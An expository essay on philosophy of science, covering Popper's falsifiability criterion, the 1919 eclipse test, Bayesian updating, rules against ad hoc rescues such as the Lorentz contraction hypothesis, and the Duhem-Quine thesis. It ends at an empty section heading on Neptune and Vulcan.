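# Unfalsifiable and self-validating theories: how a theory can absorb contrary evidence, and how to tell when it should not

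## The problem Popper set: theories that nothing seems to contradict

An unfalsifiable theory is one that no possible observation would contradict. A self-validating theory also contains claims that turn apparent evidence against it into neutral or even favourable evidence. Much of the philosophical work on both responds to the Viennese philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who argued that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. But good theories have also survived failed predictions, because the fault turned out to lie in some other assumption. The subject is therefore largely about how to tell a sound explanation of a failed prediction from an evasion.

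### Adler and Einstein in 1919

Popper traced his interest in the problem to his student days in Vienna, just after the collapse of the Austrian Empire. Popper (1962) recalled in *Science* that he and his fellow students were discussing four new theories: Einstein's relativity, Marx's theory of history, Freud's psychoanalysis, and the "individual psychology" of Alfred Adler, who had broken with Freud and explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper also helped Adler in his social work with children in the city's working-class districts. In 1919 he told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to him particularly Adlerian. Adler explained it without difficulty, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it was now presumably thousand-and-one-fold.

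Popper's point was that if Adler had read each earlier case in the light of his theory, as he read this one, the thousand cases showed only that someone could read them that way. Popper illustrated this with two men, one who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. A follower of Freud can attribute the first act to repression and the second to sublimation, the redirection of an unacceptable impulse into an admirable act. A follower of Adler can say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared commit a crime and the second that he dared attempt a rescue. Every human behaviour Popper could think of would fit both theories.

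A theory isn't flawed just because it can explain two opposite events. Newton's mechanics explains both a stone that rises and a stone that falls, but a physicist can measure how someone threw the stone before seeing where it goes, and the theory then rules out one of the two outcomes. If the analyst learns of the repression only from the drowning, and of the sublimation only from the rescue, the theory has ruled out neither outcome. Popper later restated the example in a stronger form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his claim that neither theory excludes any person's acting in any way, "whatever the outward circumstances".

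By contrast, observations could contradict general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravitation. It implies that the Sun bends starlight passing near it, so that stars close to its edge appear slightly displaced. Astronomers can photograph such stars only during a total eclipse, and they compare these photographs with ones of the same stars taken at night. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, give the three possible shifts that astronomers hoped to decide between. Einstein's theory predicted a shift of 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). A theory in which light has weight but space is not curved predicted 0.87, and the third possibility was no shift. Einstein's calculation contained no quantity that he could adjust afterwards.

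Two British expeditions observed the eclipse of 29 May 1919, one at Sobral in Brazil and one on the island of Principe off West Africa. The best set of plates, from Sobral, gave 1.98 arcseconds with an uncertainty of 0.18, which is compatible with Einstein's value and about six standard deviations from the so-called Newtonian one. The plates from Principe gave 1.61, with a much larger uncertainty of 0.45. What impressed Popper was the risk. Had the effect been clearly absent, the theory would have been refuted, and before Einstein everybody would have expected it to be absent. (In a footnote he admitted some oversimplification, since classical physics could yield about half the effect.)

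Popper told this story in a 1953 lecture, and it may be tidier than the actual events. In *Popper, Otto Selz, and the Rise of Evolutionary Epistemology*, ter Hark (2004) found no document establishing what Popper thought about the problem in 1919, and no trace of it in his earliest manuscripts from the 1920s. In a 1927 thesis, Popper still described his own method as essentially inductive, though he later attacked the inductive view of science. The biography matters little to the argument, but it is safer to date only the examples to 1919, not the idea.

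### Why one counterexample outweighs many confirmations

Popper's contrast rests on the logic of universal statements, those of the form "all A are B". However many white swans people have seen, the next one may be black, so no number of them proves that all swans are white. A single black swan proves that the statement is false. Popper, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of his *Logic of Scientific Discovery*, called this an asymmetry between verifiability and falsifiability. The refuting argument has a form that logicians call modus tollens:

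- If the theory is true, we will observe O.
- We do not observe O.
- Therefore the theory is false.

This is a valid deduction. Arguing from a successful prediction, from "we observe O" to "the theory is true", is invalid because O might also follow from another theory. The asymmetry is reversed for statements of existence. Finding one unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but no failure to find one could prove that they don't.

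A statement can also be safe from refutation because it is empty. Popper's example was "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow", which no weather could contradict and which therefore gives no information about the weather. "It will rain here tomorrow" is informative because it might turn out false. Popper argued more generally that the more a law of nature prohibits, the more information it carries.

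Scientific theories can seldom be tested as directly as a sentence about swans. To derive a prediction, a scientist has to add further assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses, such as that the instruments work and that nothing has disturbed the conditions. Popper himself said that predictions follow from a theory only with the help of other statements that scientists already accept. If a theory and an auxiliary hypothesis together imply a result that does not occur, at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not identify which. Michael Gordin, a historian of science writing in *Boston Review*, gives the example of an instrument that should read 32.8 but reads 5.63. The theory may be wrong, but the instrument may be broken, or the experimenter may have set up the wrong conditions. The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine drew broader conclusions from this point.

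The eclipse test itself depended on such an assumption. A second telescope at Sobral, an astrograph, produced blurred star images during the eclipse. The official report attributed the blurring to the Sun heating the mirror that fed light into the telescope. *Not Only Because of Theory* (Kennefick, 2007) recounts that the report left open whether the heat had changed the scale of the photographs or only blurred them. The plates gave a shift of 0.93 arcseconds if the scale had changed, close to the Newtonian value, and 1.52 if it had not, much closer to Einstein's. The astronomers set these plates aside.

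In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that this choice reflected the bias of Arthur Eddington, who led the Principe expedition and favoured Einstein. They thought the discarded plates deserved about as much weight as Eddington's own. Their argument does not hold up well. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody found that Earman and Glymour had treated the scatter among individual plates as the full uncertainty of the average, which leaves out the systematic error that made the astrograph suspect. When Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody combined all three sets using standard weighting methods, the result was slightly above Einstein's value. Eddington did not make the decision either. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, directed the analysis of the Sobral plates, and according to *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) he did not share Eddington's leaning. His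 team showed that the astrograph's measurements could match Newton's value only if its magnification had changed greatly during the eclipse.

The astronomers also had a reason unrelated to relativity to distrust the astrograph. It was out of focus during the eclipse and back in focus that evening, though nobody had adjusted it. But if they had only had the astrograph's results, whether they leaned towards Newton or Einstein would have depended on what they assumed about a mirror. Popper's model example of a risky prediction was therefore risky only given assumptions of this kind.

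### What the criterion was meant to do

Popper's "problem of demarcation" is the task of separating the statements of empirical science from all others, including those of mathematics, logic, metaphysics and pseudo-sciences such as astrology. He proposed that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would conflict with it. Such a theory is falsifiable, and the observation statements that would contradict it are its potential falsifiers.

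Falsifiability is not a test of truth. A false theory can meet the criterion, since any theory that experiment has refuted was open to refutation. A doctrine that fails it may still contain something true. Popper's example was the claim that the Moon causes the tides, which descends from astrological ideas about the influence of the heavens. Galileo wrongly rejected it, probably because of that origin.

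Popper wrote that falsifiability "draws a line inside meaningful language, not around it," although critics have often read it as a test of meaning. Members of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active between the wars, had proposed that a statement is meaningful only if someone could in principle verify it. Popper objected that nobody can conclusively verify a universal law, so their proposal would exclude physics as well as the metaphysics it was aimed at. He thought much of what Freud and Adler said was important and might one day become part of a testable psychology, and he credited speculative atomism, a metaphysical idea for most of its history, with having helped science. He presented his own criterion as a proposed convention that people should judge by its usefulness, not as a boundary he had discovered in nature.

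The line has still had practical consequences. In 1982 an American judge, William Overton, struck down an Arkansas law that required schools to give equal time to "creation science", a version of the Genesis story presented as science. One of his grounds, Gordin recounts, was that creation science was not falsifiable.

### Degrees of belief

Popper called a theory that survives serious attempts to refute it "corroborated", but he would not call it probable. He argued that justifying such a probability would require a principle of induction, which would need a further principle to justify it, and so on without end. Many philosophers and statisticians disagree. They assign beliefs degrees from 0 to 1 and ask how evidence should change them. This approach, known as Bayesianism, can address how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory, whereas Popper's logic only classifies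 the theory as "refuted" or "not refuted".

In an example from Metcalf's *Bayesianism* (2022), someone lays one card from a full deck of 52 face down. The probability that it is an ace is 4/52, about 7.7 percent. This is the prior, the probability before the new evidence comes in. The person then turns over ten more cards and finds no ace. All four aces are now among the 42 unseen cards, so the probability that the face-down card is an ace rises to 4/42, about 9.5 percent. This is the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account.

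Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that works where nobody can count cards:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

H is the hypothesis, here that the face-down card is an ace, and E is the evidence, ten cards without an ace. P(H) is the prior and P(H | E) is the posterior. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is its overall probability, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the face-down card is an ace, three aces remain among the other 51 cards, so P(E | H), the chance of drawing ten cards without an ace, is about 51.2 percent. P(E) is about 41.3 percent. The posterior is therefore 0.077 × 0.512 / 0.413, or about 0.095.

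The probability rose because 51.2 is larger than 41.3. Evidence that is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true leaves the probability unchanged. This explains Popper's complaint about Adler in numerical terms. If Adler was bound to find inferiority feelings in every case, whether or not his theory was true, then even a thousand such findings gave it no support. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point in *Your Strength as a Rationalist*: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." The eclipse is the opposite case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses it as its opening example. When a theory implies a result that people had thought very unlikely, P(E) is small, and observing the result raises the theory's probability steeply.

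The rule is more lenient than Popper's criterion in one way, because a theory that makes one outcome more likely than another can gain or lose support even if it strictly rules out neither. But it is also strict, because no one can consistently expect a hypothesis to gain support from both a result and its opposite. The prior is an average of the possible posteriors, weighted by how probable each result is. If ten cards without an ace raise the probability from 7.7 to 9.5 percent, then finding at least one ace among the ten must lower it, in this case to about 6.4 percent.

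### Three complaints

Popper made three separate complaints about the Viennese theories. They are easy to confuse because he made them in the same few pages, often about the same people.

One way a theory can escape contradiction is by forbidding nothing. Popper made this charge against Freud and Adler. It concerns what the theory implies, so a critic can raise it before any evidence comes in, by asking for one possible observation that would contradict the theory. Where the charge is justified, the theory's defenders don't need to explain away failed predictions, because they have made none that could fail.

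The complaint that defenders always find an excuse is about what people do over time, and it applies only if the theory did forbid something. Popper's example was Marxism. Marx had expected the revolution to come first in the most developed economies, but the first communist revolutions came in relatively undeveloped ones. Popper said that Marx's followers, instead of accepting the refutation, reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Sepetyi, in *The Demarcation Problem*, holds that falsifiability has two aspects, the logical content of a theory and the critical attitude of the people who work on it. A perfectly testable theory may therefore still have stubborn defenders. A single excuse doesn't prove that someone is being stubborn, as Dyson's blurred plates show. A rescue is any change to an auxiliary hypothesis that saves a theory from a failed prediction, whether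 or not the change is justified, and Popper later proposed rules about which rescues scientists should refuse. If defenders keep altering a theory to fit whatever happens, they can end up with one that forbids nothing, which is what Popper believed had happened to Marxism.

The last complaint is that the theory counts failures as successes. "Whatever happened always confirmed it," Popper wrote of the theories his friends admired. A Marxist found confirmation in what the newspaper reported and also in what it left out. Believers attributed disbelief to class interest or to repressions that still needed treatment, so disbelief became one more thing the theory explained. This is a worse fault than emptiness. Nobody thinks a wet day supports "It will rain or not rain," but these believers claim support from both a result and its opposite, and the card example shows that the two cannot both support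 a theory. Disbelief can be evidence for a theory if the theory makes disbelief more likely than it would otherwise be. But then belief must be evidence against it, so if a factory owner's rejection of Marxism supports the theory, a factory owner's conversion must count against it.

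## What falsifiability means, and Popper's rules against rescuing a theory

Popper's complaint that Freud's and Adler's theories forbid nothing depends on what it means for a theory to forbid something. He defined this exactly in *Falsifiability*, the fourth chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, and added rules about what scientists may do when a prediction fails. The definition is clear but has some odd consequences. The rules have held up less well, and Popper had to admit that he was wrong about the hypothesis he used to illustrate a bad way to rescue a theory.

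### Potential falsifiers and empirical content

In Popper's terminology, a basic statement reports something observable at a particular place and time, such as "There is a black swan on this pond now." A basic statement can be false, as long as it doesn't contradict itself. A theory is falsifiable if it contradicts some basic statements, which are its potential falsifiers, and permits others. Popper required it to permit some because a self-contradictory theory conflicts with every basic statement, and so gives no information about which ones to expect.

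Popper rejected the test of whether a theory yields predictions because unfalsifiable theories can pass it. For example, "Every occurrence has a cause" and "A catastrophe is occurring here" together imply that this catastrophe has a cause. But no observation could contradict the claim that every occurrence has a cause, since someone who looks for a cause and finds none can suppose that it is hidden.

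The empirical content of a theory is the set of its potential falsifiers, that is, everything observable that it rules out. Consider two laws:

- All heavenly bodies move in circles.
- All planets move in ellipses.

The law about circles is more general, because planets are only some of the heavenly bodies, and more precise, because a circle is a special case of an ellipse. Any observation that contradicts the law about ellipses also contradicts the law about circles, since a planet whose path is not an ellipse is a heavenly body whose path is not a circle. But a comet on a long elliptical orbit, or a planet whose orbit is slightly flattened, contradicts only the law about circles. The law about circles therefore has all the potential falsifiers of the other law and more. (Popper also compared theories by how many observations it takes to contradict them, which he called a theory's dimension.)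 The law about circles is false despite having more content, but the extra content makes its error easier to find.

### Statements that fit the definition badly

A bare claim of existence, such as "There is a white raven", has no potential falsifiers, since no failed search can disprove it, and Popper accepted that such statements are not empirical. It follows, strangely, that "All ravens are black" is empirical but its denial is not, even though a single white raven would prove the denial true. Popper replied that following from an observation report does not show that a statement is empirical, since logical truths follow from every report. This reply is not fully convincing, because "There is a white raven" follows only from particular reports, so observation clearly bears on it. The problem is smaller in practice, because scientists usually say where or how to look, as in "There is a white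 raven in the New York zoo", which a visitor can check.

Statements of probability raise a more serious difficulty. A fair coin has about a 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ chance of landing heads 100 times in a row. No finite run of tosses strictly contradicts the claim that the coin is fair, so by the logical definition the claim has no potential falsifiers. Much of modern physics consists of claims like this. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) added a methodological rule that physicists should treat a sufficiently improbable result as forbidden by the hypothesis if they can reproduce it. This rule is sensible and resembles what statisticians do, but someone has to choose a threshold for improbability, which Bayes' rule does not require.

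The definition also lets in untestable claims when they are combined with testable ones. Suppose someone asserts that all planets move in ellipses and that an undetectable spirit accompanies each one. Whatever contradicts the part about ellipses contradicts the whole, so the whole is falsifiable. Popper thought this harmless because he was only asking which systems belong to empirical science, and he acknowledged that even Newton's theory may contain metaphysical elements. It would be a problem for a criterion of meaning, because a nonsensical sentence doesn't become meaningful when a meaningful one is added to it. Scientists who manage to separate a theory's testable part from its untestable part know they can drop the untestable one, but often nobody has separated them. We therefore learn little about the rest of a doctrine by showing that it has one potential falsifier, which is one reason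 the philosopher Larry Laudan later attacked the whole project of demarcation.

### Accepting a falsification

Popper (1983), in *Realism and the Aim of Science*, called falsifiability "a purely logical affair", which does not depend on whether scientists would accept any particular result as refuting the theory. Falsification is the actual rejection of a theory because of evidence, and Popper gave it separate rules. Scientists must have accepted basic statements that contradict the theory, but a few stray reports are not enough. They need a reproducible effect, described by a modest hypothesis that has itself passed tests. Establishing that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo would be enough to falsify "All ravens are black". When the biologist J. H. Woodger asked how many times someone must reproduce an effect, Popper answered that in some cases the number is zero. Even if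 the ravens have died, a visitor to the zoo can still question witnesses and examine documents.

The reports themselves are not certain. Even "Here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone sees, because "glass" and "water" refer to things that behave in lawlike ways. Popper held that scientists decide at some point that they have tested a report enough. Critics object that this makes falsification arbitrary. *Stanford Encylopedia Criticisms*, a defence of Popper on the blog Critical Rationalism, answers that anyone can reopen the decision by testing the report further, and that Popper never offered a refutation as a proof. On this view, theories, experimental results and refutations are all conjectures. This reply meets the charge of arbitrariness reasonably well, but it causes difficulties for Popper's talk of "evading" refutations.

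### Four ways out, and a rule for each

Popper developed his rules in reply to conventionalism, the view that laws of nature are definitions people have chosen. On this view, the melting point of lead is part of what "lead" means. A metal that resembled lead in every other way but melted at a different temperature would not refute anything, because it would not be lead. Popper thought conventionalism was consistent, but he objected that when new experiments threaten an accepted theory, a conventionalist can always keep the theory and will learn nothing from the experiments. He listed four ways of keeping a threatened theory, which he called conventionalist stratagems, and proposed a rule against each.

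| Way out | Example | Popper's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Add or change an auxiliary hypothesis | Moving bodies shrink by just enough to hide their motion | Accept the change only if it makes the system more testable |
| Change a definition | A black swan does not count as a swan | Treat the result as a new theory and test it afresh |
| Doubt the experimenter | The observer was careless, or lied | Accept the experiment, or answer it with another experiment |
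| Doubt the theorist | Someone cleverer will one day derive the right result | Ignore derivations that nobody has produced |

Popper acknowledged that such ways out exist, though critics sometimes present them as a fatal discovery. Forrester's *Popper vs Conventionalism* collects the passages in which he did so. In one, Popper wrote that the logical form of a system of statements cannot settle whether it is a set of definitions or an empirical theory. This seems to conflict with his later remark that falsifiability is a purely logical affair, but the two are compatible if the logical test applies once people have fixed what their words mean. "All swans are white" has potential falsifiers if "swan" refers to a kind of bird that people identify by other features, but none if whiteness is part of the definition. Popper's rules are meant to stop anyone from making the bold claim first and retreating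 to the definition afterwards.

The rule about auxiliary hypotheses is the most important of the four, because scientists change these hypotheses all the time and are often right to. Popper's example of a good auxiliary hypothesis was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which says that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same quantum state. It rules out many arrangements physicists would otherwise have thought possible. Popper allowed an exception for single events, so scientists may attribute one odd measurement to error even if nobody can repeat it.

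Popper also warned against enforcing the rule too strictly. In some radioactive decays, electrons come out with less energy than the law of conservation of energy seems to require. Pauli suggested that an undetected particle, later named the neutrino, carries off the rest. At first he had no hope of anyone finding independent evidence for it, and Popper called the hypothesis ad hoc until new methods made tests possible. In *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*, the philosopher Gregory Bamford (1989) says he thinks this confuses two kinds of testability. The neutrino hypothesis was always testable in the logical sense, he points out, because observations that would contradict it were conceivable from the start, but physicists lacked the equipment to test it. If "ad hoc" means "nobody can test it yet", the label depends on the state of technology and is a poor reason to reject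 an idea.

Conjunctions cause trouble here too, because a defender can make any rescue more testable by attaching an unrelated prediction, for instance about next week's weather. Popper saw this and required that some of the new predictions also succeed. But as Bamford notes, a lucky guess about the weather would not make the rescue any less contrived. The new test has to bear on the changed assumption itself, and simply comparing how much two systems forbid does not guarantee this.

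### The contraction hypothesis

Popper's example of a bad auxiliary hypothesis came from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium, the aether, at a fixed speed c. An apparatus moving through the aether should therefore be able to detect its own motion. In the 1880s Albert Michelson, later with Edward Morley, split a beam of light and sent the two halves along two arms at right angles, with a mirror at the end of each. Giovanelli (2017), in *Lorentz Contraction vs. Einstein Contraction*, describes how the returning beams combined to form a pattern of light and dark fringes, which should have shifted when the experimenters rotated the apparatus. If both arms have length L and the apparatus moves at speed v, the aether theory gives these times for the round trip:

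- along the direction of motion: 2L / [c(1 − v²/c²)]
- across it: 2L / [c√(1 − v²/c²)]

The trip along the direction of motion takes longer, so turning the apparatus should change the pattern. Michelson and Morley did not find this change. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz independently suggested that bodies moving through the aether shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − v²/c²). This would make the two travel times equal. At the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres per second, the shrinkage would be about five parts in a billion. A ruler laid alongside the arm could not reveal it because the ruler would shrink as well.

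Popper wrote in 1934 that this hypothesis had no falsifiable consequences and merely restored the agreement between theory and experiment. In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed that he was wrong. The hypothesis makes the two times equal only if the arms have the same length. If their lengths are L₁ and L₂, the times differ by 2(L₁ − L₂) / [c√(1 − v²/c²)], which depends on v. As the Earth turns and moves around the Sun, its speed through the aether changes, so the fringes should drift. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike carried out an experiment of this kind, published in 1932, and did not find the drift. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, adds that the aether theory without contraction also predicted a drift, but a different one. The contraction hypothesis therefore had its own testable consequence, and the test went against it, at least when the hypothesis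 stood alone. (If moving clocks also run slow, as in Lorentz's fuller theory, the predicted drift disappears.)

*Independent Testability*, a 1980 paper, disputes Grünbaum's argument. It contends that the two experiments are too similar for one to count as an independent test, and that the practical limits of the Kennedy-Thorndike apparatus may have left it unable to test the aether theory without contraction. Popper accepted Grünbaum's argument and, in a footnote to the English edition, called his own claim a mistake. But he suggested that the hypothesis was still less testable than Einstein's special relativity and so might illustrate degrees of ad hocness. Bamford objects that a hypothesis either has an independent test or lacks one.

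Popper's fallback also requires a way to compare how testable two theories are. This was easy with the laws about circles and ellipses, because one law implies the other. A rescue, however, replaces an assumption with one that contradicts it. The aether theory with rigid arms forbids Michelson and Morley's result and permits the shift they were looking for, while the theory with shrinking arms does the reverse, so neither theory's set of potential falsifiers contains the other's. Worrall (2003), in *Adhocness and Content-Increase*, recounts how Grünbaum criticised five of Popper's six definitions of content in 1976, mainly on these grounds. The sixth defines content as 1 minus the theory's probability. Popper believed that every universal law has probability zero, so every such law would have a content of 1, and replacing one with another could never increase it.

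Worrall tries to save part of the idea. Newton's theory contradicts Galileo's law that falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, because gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre. But the acceleration differs by less than 0.002 percent between the top and bottom of the Tower of Pisa. Newton's theory therefore implies a close substitute for Galileo's law, which nobody at the time could have told apart from the original, and it also covers the planets. So Newton's theory can reasonably be said to have more content, even though the strict comparison fails. Popper's rule can then be used in clear cases, but it requires some judgement about which differences matter.

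It is also doubtful that physicists disliked the contraction hypothesis because they thought it untestable. Schindler quotes Michelson calling it "rather artificial" and Lorentz admitting that it at first seemed far-fetched. Lorentz had to assume that the forces between molecules change with motion in the same way as electrical forces, and he conceded that there was no reason to. Schindler concludes that scientists call a hypothesis ad hoc when neither the theory it protects nor other accepted theories give a reason to believe it. Giovanelli shows, however, that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach denied in 1925 that the contraction hypothesis was ad hoc.

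Bamford finds something similar in an older case. Galileo's telescope showed mountains and craters on the Moon, which many followers of Aristotle believed to be a perfect sphere. Lodovico della Colombe replied that a smooth, transparent crystal filled the valleys and covered the peaks. His reply was testable, although philosophers have cited it as an untestable rescue, because a visitor to the Moon could climb its mountains if Galileo was right but not if Colombe was. It was a bad hypothesis because nobody had any evidence for the crystal, and because the crystal would have had to lie in exactly the places that saved the doctrine.

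### Marxism and natural selection

Popper's best-known example of a bad rescue is Marxism. Besides forecasting where revolution would begin, Marx predicted that capitalism would destroy itself and give way to common ownership, and Popper counted both as scientific predictions that had failed. Marxists could then have given up the theory or proposed a testable reason for the failure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the kind of reply Popper had in mind instead blamed counter-revolutionaries for capitalism's survival, without specifying which actions had saved it or what to expect next. This left only the claim that economic motives and class struggle pervade social life, which is vague enough to fit almost any history. Popper wrote in 1974 that Marxism "broke the methodological rule that we must accept falsification". The charge is fair against anyone who argued this way,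 but it doesn't apply to a Marxist who explained the failure with a testable hypothesis, so it can't settle the status of every version of Marxism.

Popper changed his mind about whether natural selection is testable. He had thought that the theory was close to a tautology, a statement true by definition. If "the fittest" means "those that leave the most offspring", then saying that the fittest leave the most offspring tells us nothing new. Even then, he valued the theory highly as a "metaphysical research programme" that raised good problems and showed biologists what a solution would look like. In a 1978 article in *Dialectica*, excerpted in Matt (2010), *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin’s theory of evolution*, he kept this view of its usefulness but announced a "recantation" about its testability and logical status. He now held that biologists can state the theory so that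 it is far from empty. For example, the claim that every organ evolved because it was useful for survival is testable, and the peacock's tail counts against it.

No observation could falsify the claim that the fittest survive if fitness is defined as survival, but the claim becomes falsifiable once a biologist specifies beforehand which trait should help and in what environment. Popper had misjudged natural selection by considering the version that defines fitness as survival.

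### Can anyone avoid a refutation?

Bamford's main objection is that Popper's rules forbid avoiding refutation, which nobody can do anyway. To refute a theory is to prove it false. Nobody can prove a true theory false, so a true theory has no refutation to avoid. If someone has proved a theory false, it stays refuted whatever its defenders do next.

Bamford applies this to both ways of responding to a failed prediction. Suppose an observation O, together with an auxiliary assumption A, implies that theory T is false. A defender may replace T with a weaker theory, as Popper's Marxists did. T is still false, and the defender now asserts a different theory, perhaps in the same words. Or the defender may reject O or A. If people know that both are true, rejecting either is an error. If they don't know this, they haven't refuted T. In Bamford's view, Popper confuses a theory with someone's belief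 in it. A person can protect a belief by refusing to look at the evidence, but this doesn't affect whether the theory is true.

A follower of Popper can answer that a refutation is meant to be provisional, not a proof. It rests on reports and assumptions that scientists have accepted for now, and later evidence can overturn it. On this reading, evading a refutation means rejecting it without good grounds, and Popper's rules define good grounds. Bamford discusses the philosopher Alan Musgrave's version of this defence. Musgrave thinks it perfectly rational to try to explain away evidence against a theory, provided that the explanation is independently testable. Without that condition, a defender of Newton could dismiss every critic as a liar, with the criticism itself as the only evidence of lying.

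Bamford responds that this makes refutation relative to a date, since scientists could refute a theory in one decade and "unrefute" it in the next. He adds that it leaves Popper unable to distinguish a real refutation from an apparent one. He is right that Popper's vocabulary suggests more finality than his philosophy allows. He also has a point that talk of evasion casts suspicion on scientists who had good reason to doubt an assumption, such as the astronomers who blamed an unknown planet for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But the reply preserves the point Popper most needed, that people have to decide, before anything is certain, whether to give up a theory or one of the assumptions used to test it, and that they can decide well or badly. The difficulty largely disappears if the rules concern rescues from failed predictions instead of escapes from refutations. Anyone defending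 the theory then has to give a reason for blaming one premise and not another.

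## Changing an assumption to save a theory: Duhem, Quine and Lakatos

When a prediction fails, a scientist has to decide which premise to blame. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1904–5 that, in physics, logic cannot settle which one. Quine later extended the argument to all beliefs and concluded that a person can keep any statement, whatever happens. Duhem's point is sound, but Quine's conclusion is much harder to defend. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher who worked in Popper's department in London, accepted Duhem's point and looked for a standard for judging a series of changes made to save a theory, instead of a single change.

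### Duhem on physics and Quine on everything

Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that "the physicist can never subject an isolated hypothesis to experimental test". He compared physicists with physiologists. A physiologist who thinks that the front roots of the spinal nerves control movement can cut one and see whether the animal still moves the corresponding part of its body. He can put his theory out of his mind while he watches. A physicist cannot put theory aside, because he needs it to adjust his instruments and interpret their readings. When his prediction fails, he learns that at least one assumption in a large group is false, but not which one.

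His main example was an experiment on light. Newton and his followers held that light consists of tiny particles, and that matter attracts them in a way that makes light travel faster in water than in air. The rival theory, that light consists of waves, implied that it travels more slowly in water. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that light was slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the test, thought it disposed of the particles. Duhem replied that the prediction also depended on what Newton's followers assumed about the forces between the particles and the water, and that physicists could probably have kept the particles by changing the forces if they had cared to. The result did not prove the wave theory either, since nobody can list every possible explanation of light. (Physicists now do say that light comes in particles, though photons are very unlike Newton's.)

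Duhem thought some choices were better than others. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory for years by adjusting auxiliary hypotheses, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not require him to, but Duhem thought that holding out any longer would have shown a lack of "good sense". Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, agrees, but regards good sense as more a problem for further study than a solution, because Duhem did not explain what it consists of. Gillies adds that Duhem himself had little of it as a physicist, since he rejected atoms, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and Einstein's relativity.

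Quine (1951) went much further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, picturing all of human knowledge, from geography to logic, as a single fabric that touches experience only at its edges. An unexpected observation requires a change somewhere in the fabric, but people have a wide choice about where to make it. "Any statement can be held true come what may," he wrote, if we change enough of our other beliefs. Someone could dismiss the observation as a hallucination or even alter the laws of logic. For the same reason, no statement is safe from revision. Quine thought that in practice people prefer simple systems and disturb their existing beliefs as little as possible, but he described these preferences as pragmatic.

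Gillies thinks Quine exaggerated how much a single test puts at risk. The astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus relied on many assumptions, but not on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar. But Gillies sides with Quine about mathematics. Duhem believed that common sense establishes Euclid's geometry, but Einstein later abandoned it as a description of physical space in his general theory of relativity.

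### A weak claim and a strong one

Two claims are called the "Duhem-Quine thesis". The weak claim is that a failed prediction does not show which assumption is wrong. The strong claim is that people can reasonably keep any theory, whatever they observe.

Lakatos illustrates the weak claim with an example in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970). A physicist believes that a thread breaks whenever its load exceeds its strength, that this thread can hold one pound, and that the iron weight on it is two pounds. The thread does not break. Perhaps damp has strengthened it, the scales are faulty, a magnet hidden in the ceiling is holding up the weight, or the laboratory assistants are misreporting the result. Each explanation makes the theory consistent with the result, so the weak claim is true. But the explanations are not equally good, because the physicist can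 test the first three by drying the thread, weighing the iron again and looking in the ceiling.

The strong claim needs its own argument, and Adolf Grünbaum denied that there is one. Suppose that a hypothesis H and an auxiliary hypothesis A together predict O, but scientists observe O′ instead. For H to help explain O′, its defender needs a new auxiliary hypothesis A′ that implies O′ when combined with H. In *The duhemian argument* (1976), Grünbaum maintained that logic does not guarantee that a suitable A′ exists, so the defender has to produce one in each case. He required A′ to be non-trivial, because otherwise the defender could always choose "If H is true, O′ will happen." Combined with H, this implies O′, but a statement of the same form is available for any hypothesis and any observation.

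*Demystifying Underdetermination*, by Laudan, distinguishes two meanings of "keeping" a theory. If it only means making the theory consistent with the evidence, the defender can always do so by deleting A without replacing it, but then loses every successful prediction that depended on A. An astronomer who gave up all assumptions about which bodies orbit the Sun would remove any conflict with observations of Uranus but could no longer calculate its position. If keeping the theory means that it must still help to imply what people observe, nobody has shown that this is always possible. Laudan reports that Quine conceded in a letter to Grünbaum that the thesis was "untenable" unless taken trivially.

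Laudan adds that even a proof that A′ always exists would not establish the strong claim. A theory can imply an observation without gaining support from it, for example if someone built the theory from that observation. And if people could reasonably keep any theory, belief in a flat Earth would be as well supported as belief in a round one.

These arguments show that a defender cannot justify saving a theory merely by citing Duhem or Quine, though they do not prove that any particular theory is beyond saving. The defender has to say which assumption he is changing and give some reason to think it false. Bayesian methods can then estimate how much the contrary evidence should lower confidence in the theory and in each assumption.

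### Neptune and Vulcan

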